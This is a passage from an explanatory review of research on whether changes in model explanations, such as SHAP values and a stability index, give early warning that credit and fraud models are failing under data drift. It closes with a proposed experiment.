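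Another test shifted an input that had no bearing on the outcome. The explanations and predictions did not change, so an alarm based on inputs would have been false. Monitoring explanations has a smaller advantage over monitoring predictions than over monitoring inputs. A classifier trained on predictions handled both kinds of case correctly, though it was less sensitive and could not identify the features responsible.

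Explanations can also shift when predictions do not. If this year's applicants have more debt but also higher incomes, the spread of predicted risks might stay the same while the explanations change. A detector that monitors explanations would raise an alarm even though the model might be working well.

It is worse for a lender when the model fails but its explanations don't change. If unemployment rises and the same kinds of applicant default more often, the applications, predictions and explanations all look normal while the model gets worse. Researchers call this concept shift, and Mougan and colleagues state that their method cannot detect it or predict a loss of performance. Their earlier workshop abstract called explanation shift a better indicator of "predictive performance changes". The journal version, *Explanation Shift* (2025), claims only that it is a more sensitive indicator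 of changes in how the model behaves.

### A direct test of lead time

Explanations and performance sometimes change together. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes an emergency-department model trained before COVID-19. Its performance fell during the pandemic and the SHAP values of its respiratory features shifted, but this doesn't establish which happened first.

Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, directly measured whether explanations change before a model fails. Their models classify graphs (networks of linked items such as payments). Each model gives a set of possible answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time, and a model fails when this rate drops. The lead is the number of time steps between the explanation alarm and the failure. They registered their predictions in advance and ran each kind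 of change 30 times, over 130 steps.

Explanation change was expected to give early warning only if the model had another signal to rely on. Suppose a credit model can identify risky borrowers from either missed payments or card balances close to the limit. If missed payments gradually become less informative, the model relies more on balances, so its explanations change while its predictions stay right, and it fails only if balances stop being informative too.

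The results mostly fit this account. Under four kinds of gradual change, the median lead was 8 to 14.5 steps. When both patterns disappeared suddenly, there was no lead. The main signal never raised an alarm in 30 runs of a harmless change. For one kind of change, models that had learned a stronger backup had a median lead of 29 steps. Among models with a weak backup, the alarm typically came 3.5 steps after the failure.

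For one of the four gradual changes, the main signal came 14 steps too late, and Szandala and Raczkowski added a second signal after seeing this. When background connections became denser, the models failed in all 30 runs and the main signal gave no warning in any of them. The second signal caught 29 of those failures, but it also raised a false alarm in one of ten harmless runs reserved for checking.

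On a real network of Bitcoin transactions, researchers introduced drift in two stages, and the main explanation-based signal came a median of 27 steps before the failure, with no false alarms in 15 control runs. Signals that did not use explanations came 30 to 32 steps before it, but had false alarms in two or three of the 15 control runs. The staging contributed to the explanation-based signal's lead, because the first stage was meant to change the explanations and the second to cause the harm. The only real failure in the data was the sudden shutdown of a darknet market, and none of the signals that worked without outcome data warned of it.

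This is good evidence that explanations can give early warning when a model degrades slowly and has something else to rely on. It supports Baviskar's attack scenario much less strongly, because an attack at full strength is more like the sudden shutdown.

### Failures without alarms, and alarms without failures

Other recent studies found explanations that hardly changed while performance fell. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added noise to the inputs of random forests and boosted trees, then compared each model's top five features by average SHAP value before and after. Five of their results show the range:

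| Data and model | AUROC before | AUROC after | Top five features still in the same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, random forest | 0.947 | 0.846 | 100% |
| Consumer spending, boosted trees | 0.854 | 0.795 | 100% |
| Crime by community, random forest | 0.902 | 0.811 | 20% |
| German credit, boosted trees | 0.720 | 0.679 | 20% |
| Criminal defendants, random forest | 0.708 | 0.707 | 60% |

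An alarm based on these rankings would have missed the first two failures, caught the next two, and probably gone off needlessly in the last case. The averages could hide changes in individual explanations, which the SRI would detect.

In the data on criminal defendants, a strong shift in age and race raised the model's rate of wrongly flagging people in the protected group from 37.8% to 70.4%, but the SHAP rankings stayed largely stable. Zafar and colleagues therefore recommend combining several monitoring methods. However, their combined system raised an alarm in all 22 main comparisons, including one in which AUROC had not changed, and they acknowledge that they still have to test for false alarms.

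Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, followed a fraud detector through four successive periods of 59,054 transactions each. Its precision-recall AUC, a measure of how well it finds rare frauds without flagging honest payments, fell by 46%. Part of the fall may be due to fraud becoming rarer, which lowers this measure even for an unchanged detector. The correlation between feature rankings in neighbouring periods stayed between 0.81 and 0.83, even between the second and third periods, when performance fell most. Faithfulness, measured by replacing the top features with typical values and recording how far the detector's score moved, fell by 9%.

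Attacks on explanations are one likely source of false alarms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews attacks on neural networks in which a tiny change to the input greatly alters gradient-based attributions but leaves the prediction almost the same. These attacks support the first premise, since the explanation changes when the prediction barely does, but they count against the third, because an alarm would go off when the model had not failed.

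Harmless changes in data processing can have a similar effect. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites experiments in which grouping people's ages into bands shifted SHAP importance, even though the model stayed the same. Ordinary differences between people add more noise. In an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), age raised the prediction for some of a patient's 50 closest matches and lowered it for others, including people of nearly the same age.

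A bank that retrains its credit model every year would expect the explanations to change. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) distinguishes healthy adaptation to new borrower behaviour from unwanted instability, but the SRI would count both as change.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

The experiment should start with a credit model that has no leaked columns and a definition of failure fixed in advance, such as a five-point fall in accuracy at the bank's cut-off. Researchers would then attack the same loans at several strengths, from near zero to 0.10, and record the SRI, AUROC, accuracy and missed defaults each time. The first premise would hold for attacks if the SRI reliably crossed its alarm level at a lower strength than the model failed at.

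Measured robustness also depends on the type of attack. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) score explanation stability and prediction robustness on the same scale from 0 to 1. For a boosted-tree model that detects cyberattacks, measured robustness was 0.98 under an attack that estimates gradients and 0.36 under one that uses only the model's output scores. Baviskar's attack on boosted trees also estimates gradients, so a different attack could change the comparison between explanations and performance.

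In the second half of the experiment, researchers would freeze the model, calculate the index for each month's applications, and wait for the loan outcomes. The lead would be the number of months between the alarm and the first month whose loans met the definition of failure. Researchers would also have to track signals that take less computation, such as changes in the inputs or in the average predicted risk. If those gave the same warning, the bank would not need SHAP values or a judge.

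Whether the index was worth using would probably depend on how often it gave false alarms. Suppose a bank monitors a model for 60 months, two of which come just before a failure. An index that catches both failures and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other months would produce about five alarms, three of them false. That might be acceptable if an alarm only prompts a review, but not if it takes the model out of service. Two failures are too few to estimate how many the index would miss, so researchers would need to pool results from many models and lenders.
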